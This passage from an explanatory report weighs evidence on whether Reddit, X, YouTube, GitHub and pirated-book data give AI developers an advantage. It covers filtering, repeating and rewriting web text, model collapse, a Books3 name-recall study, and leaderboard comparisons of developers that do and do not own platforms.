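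Code could raise a score only if it was better than the web pages it replaced, because the total amount of text was fixed. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) distinguishes this "competitive" design from an "additive" one, in which code is added to a fixed amount of ordinary language. According to its review of earlier work, all the training mixes in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, a 2024 study by Aryabumi and colleagues, were competitive. A competitive test suits a developer that already has more text than it has the compute to train on, while a developer that is running out of text would learn more from an additive test.

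Code may also help models act as agents. To run a search or open a file, a model usually writes a "tool call", a short instruction in a strict format with many brackets, colons and quotation marks. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) argues that small models trained mostly on code produce this format more readily because the same symbols are common in code and rare in prose. Code also provides billions of examples in which every bracket is closed. If this is why code helps, GitHub is convenient but probably not necessary, since a simple program can generate any number of correctly formatted examples.

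Some tests make GitHub look more useful than it is, because programmers often upload copies of benchmarks to public projects. Soldaini and colleagues found more than 90% of the HumanEval programming problems in Dolma, and they excluded such tests from their comparisons. A developer that included them might attribute a high score to GitHub's code in general when the model had been trained on the answers.

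GitHub no longer controls access to much of the code it hosts. The Stack contains projects whose licences allow almost any reuse, and Dolma's share of it, from a copy made in March 2023, came to 411 billion tokens after filtering. The Stack leaves out public GitHub projects with stricter licences or none. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, could still make newer code harder to collect.

### No test at frontier scale

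No developer appears to have published a comparison of frontier-scale models trained with and without all of Reddit, X or YouTube. Cost is one reason. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter per token. By that rule, the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 50,000 times as much computing as the largest models in DataDecide. A fair comparison would need at least two training runs at the Llama model's scale.

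Small experiments are an imperfect guide to what those runs would find. Magnusson and colleagues compared pairs of training sets and found that results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better set for a billion-parameter model about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That error rate is acceptable for a developer that can test again at a larger size, but it is a weak basis for predicting what a model hundreds of times larger would lose without Reddit, especially in knowledge of rare facts.

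A developer with access to an archive could get a better answer by running the Olmo team's less compute-intensive kind of ablation on a partly trained large model, instead of training two models from scratch. Google could do this with YouTube transcripts, and the companies that license Reddit's archive could do it with Reddit data.

Buyers and owners of platform data have little reason to publish what they find. Buyers do not want to raise the price, as with Meta's tests on books, and an owner that found its archive nearly worthless would not want its investors or competitors to know. The lack of a published gain therefore should not count as evidence that no gain exists. A platform's size or popularity is not a substitute for the missing experiment either. The public results so far rule out very little about rare knowledge in large models, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who claims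 that a particular platform is essential for general ability.

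## Experiments with filtering, repeating and rewriting web text

A developer who cannot get a platform's text can try to get more out of text that anyone can crawl by choosing better pages, training on the same pages several times, or having a model rewrite them. Researchers have tested all three methods, often with larger models than those used in the published experiments on platform text.

### How a quality classifier works

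A quality classifier is a small program that predicts how useful a page will be for training. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe making one using FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of cleaned text from Common Crawl. They had a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 score 460,000 of the pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They instructed it to focus on school-level knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

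Running such a large model on all of FineWeb would have cost far too much, so the team trained a cheaper scorer to imitate it. An existing program turned each page into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the scorer learned how to weight those numbers to approximate Llama's scores. The team trained it on 410,000 pages and tested it on the other 50,000.

Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of computing time on H100 AI chips. The team kept every page that scored at least 3. The result, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original.

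To measure the effect, the team trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens from each version. The filter raised the score from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects for which guessing would give 25%. It also raised the score from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting text from Wikipedia and academic papers, but generally worse than the one trained on ordinary FineWeb at predicting posts from Reddit and Twitter. A filter that raises exam scores may therefore remove some of the everyday writing that platforms specialise in, without the loss showing up in those scores.

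### Better filtering or more sources

DCLM, the open corpus whose filter was trained partly on text from a Reddit forum, came out of a project to compare ways of choosing training text. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives researchers 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl to choose from. Each then trains a model with the same design, settings and number of tokens, so differences in the models' scores should come mainly from the choice of text.

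The organisers ran 416 experiments of their own. Their best classifier used only words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it to distinguish about 200,000 good examples from 200,000 random web pages. The good examples were forum posts and a public collection of instructions with answers. The organisers then kept the highest-scoring tenth of the pages.

The choice of examples mattered a lot. The main score covers 22 tasks, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A seven-billion-parameter model scored 41.0 with these examples, 35.7 with good examples from Wikipedia, and 34.7 with pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts. Keeping the top 20% of pages instead of the top 10% lowered the score from 41.0 to 38.7.

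The team also tested whether other sources could improve on web text. They replaced a third of the training text with Wikipedia, books, research papers, Stack Exchange posts and GitHub code, and did this for four sets of web pages. These are the scores of models with 1.4 billion parameters:

| Web pages | Web pages only | With other sources | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 | +2.2 |
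| RedPajama | 24.0 | 25.7 | +1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 | +1.4 |
| DCLM | 31.1 | 29.9 | −1.2 |

Adding the other sources helped when the web pages were poorly filtered and hurt when the pages were well filtered. Switching from C4 to DCLM raised the score by 7.4 points, over three times the largest gain from the other sources. So at least for general ability, a developer with average web text would gain more from a better filter than from adding sources that people considered superior.

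The experiment does not show that a developer could do without those sources altogether. Common Crawl already contains pages from sites like Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, so the experiment mostly tested whether adding a separate, larger amount of that material helps. It also favoured the web pages, because each model trained on only 29 billion tokens and there was far more web text to choose from. The 22 tasks mainly tested language and common sense, and when the team later trained a larger model for general use, they added collections of code and mathematics.

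### Choosing topics and formats

Filtering also changes the balance of subjects. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted Common Crawl pages into 24 topics, such as health or history, and 24 formats, such as tutorials or question-and-answer forums. They used hundreds of tiny models to find a good blend, much as the Olmo team did, and then trained billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens each.

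Wettig and colleagues started from a baseline dataset that had gone through simple rule-based filtering and deduplication but no quality classifier. Models trained on it averaged 51.6 on nine tests. Reweighting the topics raised the average to 53.7, reweighting the formats raised it to 53.4, and reweighting both raised it to 54.6. That was slightly better than the FineWeb-Edu filter, at 54.2, and combining the filter with both reweightings gave 56.2. They also copied only the FineWeb-Edu filter's balance of topics and formats, choosing pages at random within each category. This reproduced 84% of the filter's average gain, but the same method reproduced only 35% of the gain from DCLM's filter.

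In this study, the best blend for MMLU gave extra weight to academic writing and question-and-answer forums, while the best one for HellaSwag, a test about everyday activities, strongly favoured tutorials. Forum text may therefore be more useful for general ability than its small share of the web suggests. But the category included forum pages from across the crawled web, so the result supports keeping forums in general. It gives no particular forum much bargaining power unless most forums close to crawlers at once.

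A broad crawl can also be a better guide to performance than a source with a good reputation. In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 64 models, each with a billion parameters, on different blends of 17 sources from the Pile, the 2020 corpus. A model's ability to predict ordinary Common Crawl pages was the best guide to its scores on most tests, although the researchers had expected Wikipedia text to be the best guide. Even the ability to predict pages from a single video game site, IGN, was about as good a guide as the ability to predict the crawl as a whole.

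Liu and colleagues then compared complete training mixes. The Pile's original mix, which its makers had chosen by judgement, had an average score of 45.1. Training only on the Common Crawl pages gave 46.8, and the blend that their method recommended gave 47.3. For general language tasks, the variety of the text seems to have mattered more than the prestige of its sources. The tests did not cover programming, so they are weak evidence about the value of GitHub data.

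### Newer recipes

The open recipes of 2025 and 2026 mostly try to keep more text without lowering its quality. *FLUX* (2026) reports getting 50 billion usable tokens from one Common Crawl release, compared with 40 billion using DCLM's method. A three-billion-parameter model trained on 60 billion tokens filtered with FLUX scored 32.14% on MMLU, against 31.98% for DCLM and 29.88% for FineWeb. The lead over DCLM is about 22 questions out of 14,000 and could easily be chance, so the larger amount of text is the more important gain.

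The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes dividing web pages into general English, science, code and mathematics and filtering each group differently. The pages came from Common Crawl and other companies' crawls, and 97 billion documents remained after exact deduplication. Beam's developers used their own text extraction program because open ones often damage formulas and code.

Good mathematical text is still hard to find. *InfiX-V1* (2026), which describes another recent model, calls it "extremely scarce" and reports that even carefully filtered open collections contain many poor or irrelevant pages. The model's developers therefore searched more widely, through general web pages, open datasets and mathematics sites. Better filtering can find useful pages that other developers have missed, but only if someone has posted them publicly.

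### Training on the same text again

Developers used to train most large language models on each page only once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure how quickly text loses value when repeated. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than an identical model that made one pass over 178 billion tokens.

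They summarised the results in a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be about as useful:

D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

U is the number of different tokens, and R is the number of passes after the first. If a developer has one trillion different tokens, four passes over them are worth about 3.7 trillion fresh tokens, and 16 passes are worth about 10.5 trillion. More passes can never raise the total above 16 trillion.

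In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that the formula is too optimistic about heavy repetition. In about a quarter of the cases they could check, a model that repeated its text ended up worse than one that stopped after a single pass, which the formula rules out. But a second pass was nearly as good as new text, with each repeated token worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one.

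The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after a number of passes given by

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

where D is the number of training tokens, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters. With 20 tokens per parameter, this is between five and six passes. With 300, it is about ten or eleven.

If these values hold for much larger models, a developer with 7.5 trillion tokens could train on them twice and get a model about as good as one trained on 14 trillion fresh tokens. By the Chinchilla formula, that model would be only slightly worse than one trained on 15 trillion fresh tokens, so a developer that lost half of its 15 trillion tokens could make up for most of the loss by repeating the rest. However, Chai and Xiong's main experiments used models with at most 361 million parameters, so this is a large extrapolation.

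Repeating a small archive helps less when the model is large. When Chai and Xiong held the amount of text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with two billion. Repeating one block of text several times before moving to the next did much more damage than spreading the repeats out. A model also cannot learn a fact from another pass if the text does not contain it, so repetition can make up for the amount of text a platform would supply, but not for its rare information.

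Some repetition may help a developer choose pages. Penedo and colleagues tried removing near-copies across all 96 of their Common Crawl releases. This removed up to 90% of the text from the oldest releases. In the one they examined, the remaining text was worse than the removed text, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Removing copies only within each release worked better.

### Rewriting web pages

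A developer can also have a model rewrite a page, so that the next model trains on the same information in different words. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) did this on a large scale at Nvidia in *Nemotron-CC*, using a 12-billion-parameter model from Mistral and treating good and bad pages differently.

The model rewrote poor pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove errors and clutter, turning 403 billion tokens into 336 billion. It rewrote the best pages in five ways, including as question-and-answer pairs, short summaries and lists of facts. This turned 451 billion tokens into about 1.5 trillion. The rest of the corpus is 4.4 trillion tokens of original text.

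To compare it with other corpora, Su and colleagues trained models with eight billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. The web text made up 73% of each mix, and the rest was the same blend of code, papers, books, patents and Wikipedia:

| Web text | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| FineWeb-Edu | 42.9 | 53.2 |
| DCLM | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC, all | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, best part | 59.0 | 60.1 |

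The best part contains 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly half of them synthetic. A model trained on it scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than one trained on DCLM. Some of this gain may come from practice with MMLU's multiple-choice format, because the rewriting instructions asked for multiple-choice questions, among other kinds. Some could also come from copies of test questions that rewriting had made harder to detect.

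The full Nemotron-CC corpus only matched DCLM on MMLU, but it has about four times as much distinct original text, which should matter more in longer training. Nvidia trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from Nemotron-CC. It scored 70.3 on MMLU, compared with 65.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size. Across all ten tests, Nvidia's model averaged just half a point higher, and it was slightly behind on six of them.

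Results from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, suggest that rewriting can do more. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), its researchers trained eight-billion-parameter models on 180 billion tokens. The model trained on DatologyAI's mix averaged 63.7 on 14 tests, compared with 61.1 for a mix using Nemotron-CC's best synthetic text and 56.6 for RedPajama, which is lightly filtered. It matched RedPajama's final score after only 23 billion tokens. But DatologyAI rewrote pages from a well-filtered part of DCLM, so the comparison with RedPajama combines the effects of filtering and rewriting.

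*BeyondWeb* is also relevant to the claim that platforms are valuable because they contain conversation. Only 2.7% of the web text it examined was conversational, even though chatting is one of the main uses of language models. Adding more conversational text improved the scores, but the benefit quickly levelled off. A developer might therefore need only a modest amount of conversation, and could make some of it by rewriting ordinary pages as dialogue. Those rewritten pages would teach a model the form of a forum thread, but they would lack the first-hand experience that forum users share.

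Rewriting has become common among leading developers. According to *BeyondWeb*, the developers of Kimi K2 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI), Qwen 2.5, Grok and GPT-5 have reported using it substantially or gaining from it. Grok's developer also runs X and can train on its users' posts, yet it still uses rewritten text. This suggests that having a large platform archive does not remove the need for rewriting.

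### Model collapse

If models train on text from other models, errors might build up. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called this "model collapse". *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) summarises their result as performance getting worse with each round of training until the model becomes useless.

Suppose, for example, that one page in 1,000 mentions a village chess club. If a model learns this frequency perfectly and writes 1,000 new pages, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the club. If the next model trains only on those pages, it never learns that the club exists, and neither does any model after it. Common facts survive much longer, so collapse tends to destroy rare information first.

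Keeping the original pages in the training set prevents this loss, because every new model can learn about the club from them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable in a simplified mathematical model if synthetic text replaces all real text in every generation. It adds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also treats a high enough share of real data as critical for stability.

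Other theoretical work is more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof of "strong model collapse", in which making just 0.1% of the training data synthetic can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. This seems hard to reconcile with Nemotron-CC, which is about 30% synthetic and produced good models.

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* counts a model as collapsed if it is significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, synthetic text could cause collapse and still be worth using. A developer that has run out of good natural text needs to know whether adding synthetic text is better than adding nothing or training on the same pages again.

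Nemotron-CC and BeyondWeb also avoid the worst case because the rewriting model works from real pages, so it does not have to supply the facts from memory, and the developers keep plenty of original text in the mix. However, these experiments cover only one generation of rewriting. Most of the machine-written pages that now end up in ordinary crawls are unlabeled, so later models may be trained on several generations of them without their developers knowing.

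This gives some support to Reddit's argument that human conversation will become more valuable. But developers already have huge amounts of human text written before chatbots were common, and they can keep using it as the real part of the mix. They will need people mainly for new information, such as whether a dishwasher released this year leaks.

### Learning from another model's outputs

Rewriting starts from an existing page, whereas distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn the teacher's style, its way of working through a problem and some of its knowledge, including knowledge from text that the student's developer never had. If a teacher has learned from licensed Reddit threads how to fix a particular dishwasher, the student can learn the repair from the teacher's answers without training on Reddit.

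Training a student model on a teacher model's output weakens a data owner's control, because a buyer's model can pass what it learned from the data to other models. But the student learns only what the teacher is asked about, and it can also learn the teacher's mistakes. *BeyondWeb* lists narrow coverage, limited variety and invented facts among the problems with having a model write training text from scratch.

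Distillation is also part of many recipes that seem to use only public text. FineWeb-Edu's scorer was trained to reproduce Llama 3's scores. Wettig and colleagues used a Llama model with 405 billion parameters to label pages, then trained small classifiers to copy its labels. They also note that the examples of good text used to train DCLM's filter were mostly conversations with GPT-4. The pages are public, but they were selected partly using models whose developers do not publish their training data.

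Some developer therefore has to train the first capable model without a teacher of equal ability. If that required a particular platform's text, distillation could help later developers catch up, but their success would not show that the text was unnecessary. Distillation is also less useful at the frontier, where a developer wants to surpass every available teacher. Model owners can also restrict the use of their models' outputs. Meta's licence did this with SwallowMath, although the Olmo team switched to another model.

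The benefit of synthetic text does not always depend on how much the model writing it knows. DatologyAI's researchers tested whether textbooks and stories written by a large model helped mainly by passing on that model's knowledge. Asking a model to summarise existing web pages worked just as well. At least some of the gain seems to come from packing a page's information into fewer words, which requires much less knowledge than writing about the subject from scratch.

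### Skill, computing power and generator models

Someone who thinks that data gives lasting power could accept all this and still argue that the scarce resources are now skilled staff, computing power and good models for rewriting text, because a developer needs all three to replace exclusive text with better use of public text.

The generator model is the least convincing of these obstacles. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared rewriting models from Google's Gemma 3 family, which anyone can download. Text from the model with one billion parameters gave a score of 15.31, and text from the one with 27 billion gave 14.76. *BeyondWeb* found little benefit from increasing the rewriter's size beyond three billion parameters. The generator also need not be better than the model it helps to train. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026)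 reports that models with three and eight billion parameters improved when trained on text rephrased by models of their own size.

Rewriting takes a lot of computing power, but less than training. Nvidia's rewriting model read about 2.7 trillion tokens and wrote 1.9 trillion. Running a model takes roughly a third as many calculations per token as training it, so the rewriting took about 15% as much computation as training Nvidia's eight-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. For a model as large as the biggest Llama 3.1, the same rewriting would add only 0.3% to the training computation. The actual percentages would be somewhat higher because chips work less efficiently when they generate text.

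Skill is harder to price. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models and used about 80,000 chip-hours to develop FineWeb. At $3 an hour, that would cost $240,000, a small sum for a company training large models. Both they and the DataComp-LM team released their data, code and models, so a newcomer does not have to repeat the work. Crawling can also be made more efficient. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a crawler that chooses links by their likely value for training and achieves over 95% of the best possible performance while visiting only 21% of the pages.

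Public recipes may still be well behind private ones. DatologyAI warns that simple rewriting methods bring small gains or even do harm, though it has a commercial interest in making the work look difficult. Leading companies keep their best filters and instructions secret, so outsiders cannot measure the gap.

Computing power is the asset most likely to be scarce, and it can partly replace skill at filtering data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of that sample. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best with the unfiltered sample after enough passes through the data. The larger models could also learn from pages whose words were in random order, probably because related words such as "France" and "Paris"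 still appeared together.

Developers with enough computing power could therefore benefit from training on the pages that filters discard. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on their entire 240-trillion-token crawl would beat training on a standard filtered version only in a run of about 10^30 calculations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current runs. They extrapolated this from samples of at most ten billion tokens, so the true figure could be very different.

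If computing power is the main constraint, Google, Meta and Microsoft will still have an advantage, because they own enormous data centres as well as large platforms. A start-up might not need YouTube's transcripts and still be unable to afford the chips to compete with Google, a problem that ordering Google to share the transcripts would not fix.

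## Comparing released models by the data their makers hold

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model with one of its data sources removed, but they can question the finished model about texts its developer probably had and about similar texts the developer probably lacked. They can also compare developers to see whether those that own large platforms have better models.

### Names blanked out of pirated books

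For their study of blanked-out names, Jia and Nagaraj used Books3, a collection of about 196,000 pirated books that the programmer Shawn Presser compiled so people could train language models on it. Meta is known to have used it for Llama. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have mostly kept their sources secret.

The sample has 12,916 books, of which 6,349 are in Books3. From each book, Jia and Nagaraj took up to 100 passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained exactly one name, and blanked out the name. The model had to supply it without being given the book's title. In one passage from Rick Riordan's *The Lightning Thief*, somebody pulls his feet up onto a branch, and the missing name is Grover. A passage this short rarely contains enough information to identify the name. People score 0% on similar tests, and none of the six models averaged more than 16%.

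Simply comparing books inside and outside Books3 would be misleading, because the books in it might be better known and a model could have learned their characters' names from reviews. Jia and Nagaraj get around this by using publication dates. Presser copied the books from a pirate library that was most active for a few years, so almost 14% of Books3 dates from 2013 and 2014, and coverage falls sharply after 2018. Jia and Nagaraj argue that whether a book came out in 2018 or 2022 should make no real difference to how much a model has learned about it, except that the 2018 book is much more likely to be in Books3.

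Economists call a factor like publication year an *instrumental variable*. Suppose that 70% of the sampled books from 2014 are in Books3, compared with 20% of those from 2022, and that a model fills in 13.0% of the blanks for 2014 and 11.5% for 2022. A difference of 50 points in coverage goes with a difference of 1.5 points in the score, so being in Books3 would be worth about 3 points to a book. The actual calculation does this for all the years at once:

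| Model | Average score | Gain from Books3 (points) | Gain relative to average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15% | 1.3 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 1.1 | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.0 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0.1 | none detectable |

A gain of 23% sounds large, but it amounts to fewer than three extra names per hundred.

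The true value of having a book's text could be higher than the study estimates. Jia and Nagaraj needed the full text of every book to make the test, and they got it from LibGen, the pirate library that Meta also trained on. Meta's models may therefore have learned from many of the books that are missing from Books3, in which case the study's results for those models partly measure the benefit of a second copy.

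The two Llama models probably had similar training data, but only the larger one gained measurably from Books3. Most published ablations use models with eight billion parameters or fewer, so they could easily miss this kind of gain.

### Popular and obscure books

Jia and Nagaraj also divided the books into four groups by the number of reviews on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, and found that access helps more with obscure books. This fits with *Memorization* (2025), which found that researchers can get a model to reproduce more of a book's text when the book is popular. The training data probably contained more copies of popular books, so one more copy adds little.

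For books with more than 1,000 reviews, the estimated effect of Books3 was negative. Jia and Nagaraj call this puzzling and suggest that having the full text might make a model worse at the task. A flaw in the comparison seems more likely. Very popular books from long before Books3's peak years tend to be classics, such as *The Catcher in the Rye*, and people quote classics all over the web. A model would know them well whether or not they were in Books3. If so, the method is wrong to assume that publication year affects the score only through Books3.

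The same problem could distort the estimates for other books, though it is hard to tell in which direction. When Jia and Nagaraj accounted for reviews and ratings, the overall gains hardly changed. That is reassuring, but a book's ratings are only a rough guide to how often people quote it.

### Sag's objection

Jia and Nagaraj believe they can refute the claim that a single source has a negligible effect on a large model's performance. In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, the copyright scholar Matthew Sag (2025) objects to their use of the word "performance". Other researchers had already used the name test to identify which books a model had memorised. Filling in a missing name is nearly the same task as predicting the next token, so the score depends heavily on whether the model has trained on that passage.

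According to Sag, one can therefore learn "almost nothing" from the score about how well a model translates, summarises or helps with brainstorming. A careful causal method does not solve this problem, because it still measures only an effect on guessing names. Sag also worries that readers in courts and governments will remember the 23% and forget the caveats.

The study's own figures support Sag on general ability. GPT-4o scored slightly lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and much weaker model, and lower than Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in its family. A test that ranks models in this order is a poor measure of general ability, and Jia and Nagaraj themselves call it narrow.

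But the objection weakens a claim about knowledge much less. Users sometimes want a model to recall an obscure fact, and the ablations did not settle whether a large model would miss such facts without a particular source. The book study indicates that it would miss some, especially where the web has few summaries.

Even so, people who ask about an obscure novel usually want to know its plot or ending rather than a name from a random passage, and a model could learn the plot and ending from one good review. As with the politically labelled tweets, the text was hard to replace only for questions about the text itself.

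### Developers with and without platforms

If owning a platform gave developers a decisive advantage, platform owners should have the best models. The Intelligence Index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, allows a rough comparison. The current version combines nine evaluations and gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning (Artificial Analysis, 2026). About 60% of the index uses private questions or hidden answers, so developers cannot easily raise their scores by training on the test.

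Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* places Anthropic first as of mid-November 2026. The score for OpenAI's best model comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which puts it five points above a predecessor that had scored 57. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) places Google third. Meta's score comes from *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026). The Chinese models' scores date from late October, and Artificial Analysis has since revised some other models' scores by a point.

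| Developer | Large platforms it owns | Reddit licence | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Anthropic | None | None known | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| OpenAI | None | Yes | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Google | Search, YouTube | Yes | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 |
| SpaceXAI | X | None known | Grok 4.7 | 50 or less |
| Moonshot AI | None | None known | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | None known | Muse Wonder | 44 |
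| DeepSeek | None | None known | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 |
| Z.ai | None | None known | GLM-5.3 | 32 |

Developers also license text from publishers and smaller sites. The table leaves out these deals, and developers do not have to announce them. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, is a major investor in OpenAI.

The figure for Grok is an upper limit. In late October, Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models and Google had the sixth, which scored 50. Grok 4.7 had come out in September, so it cannot have scored above 50, assuming Artificial Analysis had run all nine evaluations on it by then. The same reasoning applies to Muse Wonder Full, another version of Meta's model.

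The last three models from China are open-weight, so anyone can download them, or soon could. Moonshot had promised to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by early November, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026).

Anthropic leads without owning a large platform, so owning one isn't necessary for leadership. It isn't sufficient either, since Meta owns three of the world's largest and trails Anthropic by 21 points. A shortage of chips is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Meta also owns enormous data centres. At least on these tests, other differences between the two companies outweigh whatever Meta gains from its users' posts.

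The platform owners do not stand out on factual knowledge either, where extra text might be expected to help most. On the part of the index that counts correct answers to factual questions, Artificial Analysis found that only Fable 5.2 did better than GPT-6.2 Astra. Even leading models still have gaps in their factual knowledge. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very difficult questions, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 78% of the reasoning questions correctly but only 58% of the knowledge questions. New text could help close that gap, although such questions depend more on specialist literature than on forum threads.

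### Other rankings and earlier months

Platform owners do better when ordinary users judge the models. On Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, Google held the first three places in the week of 16 to 22 November. Muse Wonder was fourth with a rating of 1511, and Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The site notes that such votes reflect preferences and do not directly test ability.

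This is roughly what we would expect if training on posts and comments taught a model to write in a way that people like. But the differences are tiny. By the usual rating formula, an eight-point lead means Muse Wonder would win about 51 of every 100 votes against Fable 5.2. Even Google's top model, at 1527, would win only about 53. A developer can also train a model directly on examples of answers that people preferred, and doesn't need a social network to do so.

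China offers a comparison between companies that work under more similar conditions. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat, and Alibaba owns some of the country's largest shopping sites. Moonshot, a start-up, has no similar platform, yet its Kimi K3 was the highest-ranked Chinese model on Arena that week, in 22nd place. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max was 26th, four points behind. That is close to a tie, which counts against the view that platform data should give its owner a clear lead.

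A developer's rank can also change quickly while its platforms stay the same. In September 2026 Google released its first model above its smaller Flash class in more than seven months. It scored 53 on an older version of the index, 23 points higher than the model before it, and returned Google to the top three, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). By 28 October Google was in first place, as reported in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and three weeks later it was third. Google owned Search and YouTube throughout, so they might have helped all of its models, but they cannot explain the changes in its rank.

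The same is true of SpaceXAI. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave Grok 4.6 an index score of 61 in August, 23 points above Grok 4.3 and two below the leader, Claude Opus 5. By late October, on the new version of the index, Grok 4.7 was at least eight points behind the leader.

Some of that drop may come from the change of tests. When Artificial Analysis introduced the new version, the gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader grew from three points to 12 without anyone releasing a new model. Meta's position also depends on the version. In September, its Muse Spark 1.3 was only five points behind the leaders on the old one, according to Artificial Analysis figures reprinted in the newsletter The Code. The order of the developers is therefore better evidence than the size of the gaps, but even the order depends on what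 the tests cover. None of the nine evaluations concentrates on household advice, slang or local knowledge, where forum posts are most likely to be hard to replace.

### Owning a platform and training on its text

A developer can train on a platform's text without owning the platform. Anthropic may have done so, and Reddit has accused it in court of taking posts without permission. Every developer in the table could have used GitHub code, the Reddit threads in open corpora, and any forum pages Common Crawl has saved. A developer may also have used platform text indirectly, by distilling a model whose maker had licensed it. Fable 5.2 therefore shows that a company can lead without owning a forum, but not that anyone could build such a model without forum text.

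This matters less for competition policy than for the science of training. Owning a platform gives a company power over competitors only if it can keep them from getting what they need, and so far platform owners have not stopped Anthropic or OpenAI from overtaking most of them. But Anthropic and OpenAI could collect much of their text before platforms began to restrict access, and a developer starting today might find it harder to do the same.

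The table also cannot separate the effect of data from the effects of money, chips, staff and training methods, because its eight developers differ in all of these at once. Muse Wonder might have scored 40 without Facebook and Instagram data, or it might still have scored 44. The book study avoids this problem by comparing books within the same model, so the developer's staff and computing power are the same for every book. It can therefore detect a difference of one point in a hundred, while even a ten-point difference due to data could go unnoticed in a table of companies.

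### What Meta and SpaceXAI have disclosed

Ownership would be a poor measure of training data if the owners did not use their own text. Meta at first said that it did not, stating in the model card for Llama 3 (a short description published with the model in 2024) that neither stage of training had included Meta user data. Meta built one of the best models that anyone could download at the time without using its own collection of social media text, the largest in private hands.

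A year later, the model card for Llama 4 listed public Facebook and Instagram posts among the training data, along with people's conversations with Meta's chatbot. Meta did not disclose their share of the mix or how much they helped. Comparing the two generations would not isolate their effect, because Llama 4 also had a different design and more training data of other kinds.

X changed its privacy policy in 2023 to allow AI models to be trained on users' posts, and in 2024 it added a setting that lets users refuse. It is less clear how the posts have affected Grok. In *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), SpaceXAI attributes the improvement over Grok 4.6 to a larger base model and longer reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. SpaceXAI made these tasks harder and favoured problems that take many hours. Grok 4.7 scored 38.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a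 set of long computing tasks, up from 20.3% for Grok 4.6.

That explanation doesn't mention posts on X. However, a company announcing a new model describes what it has changed, so it would have no reason to mention a source that every version of Grok had used. X may also be more useful to Grok through retrieval than through training, because Grok can search recent posts while answering a question. That would be an advantage for a product that deals with breaking news, even if training on the same posts added nothing.

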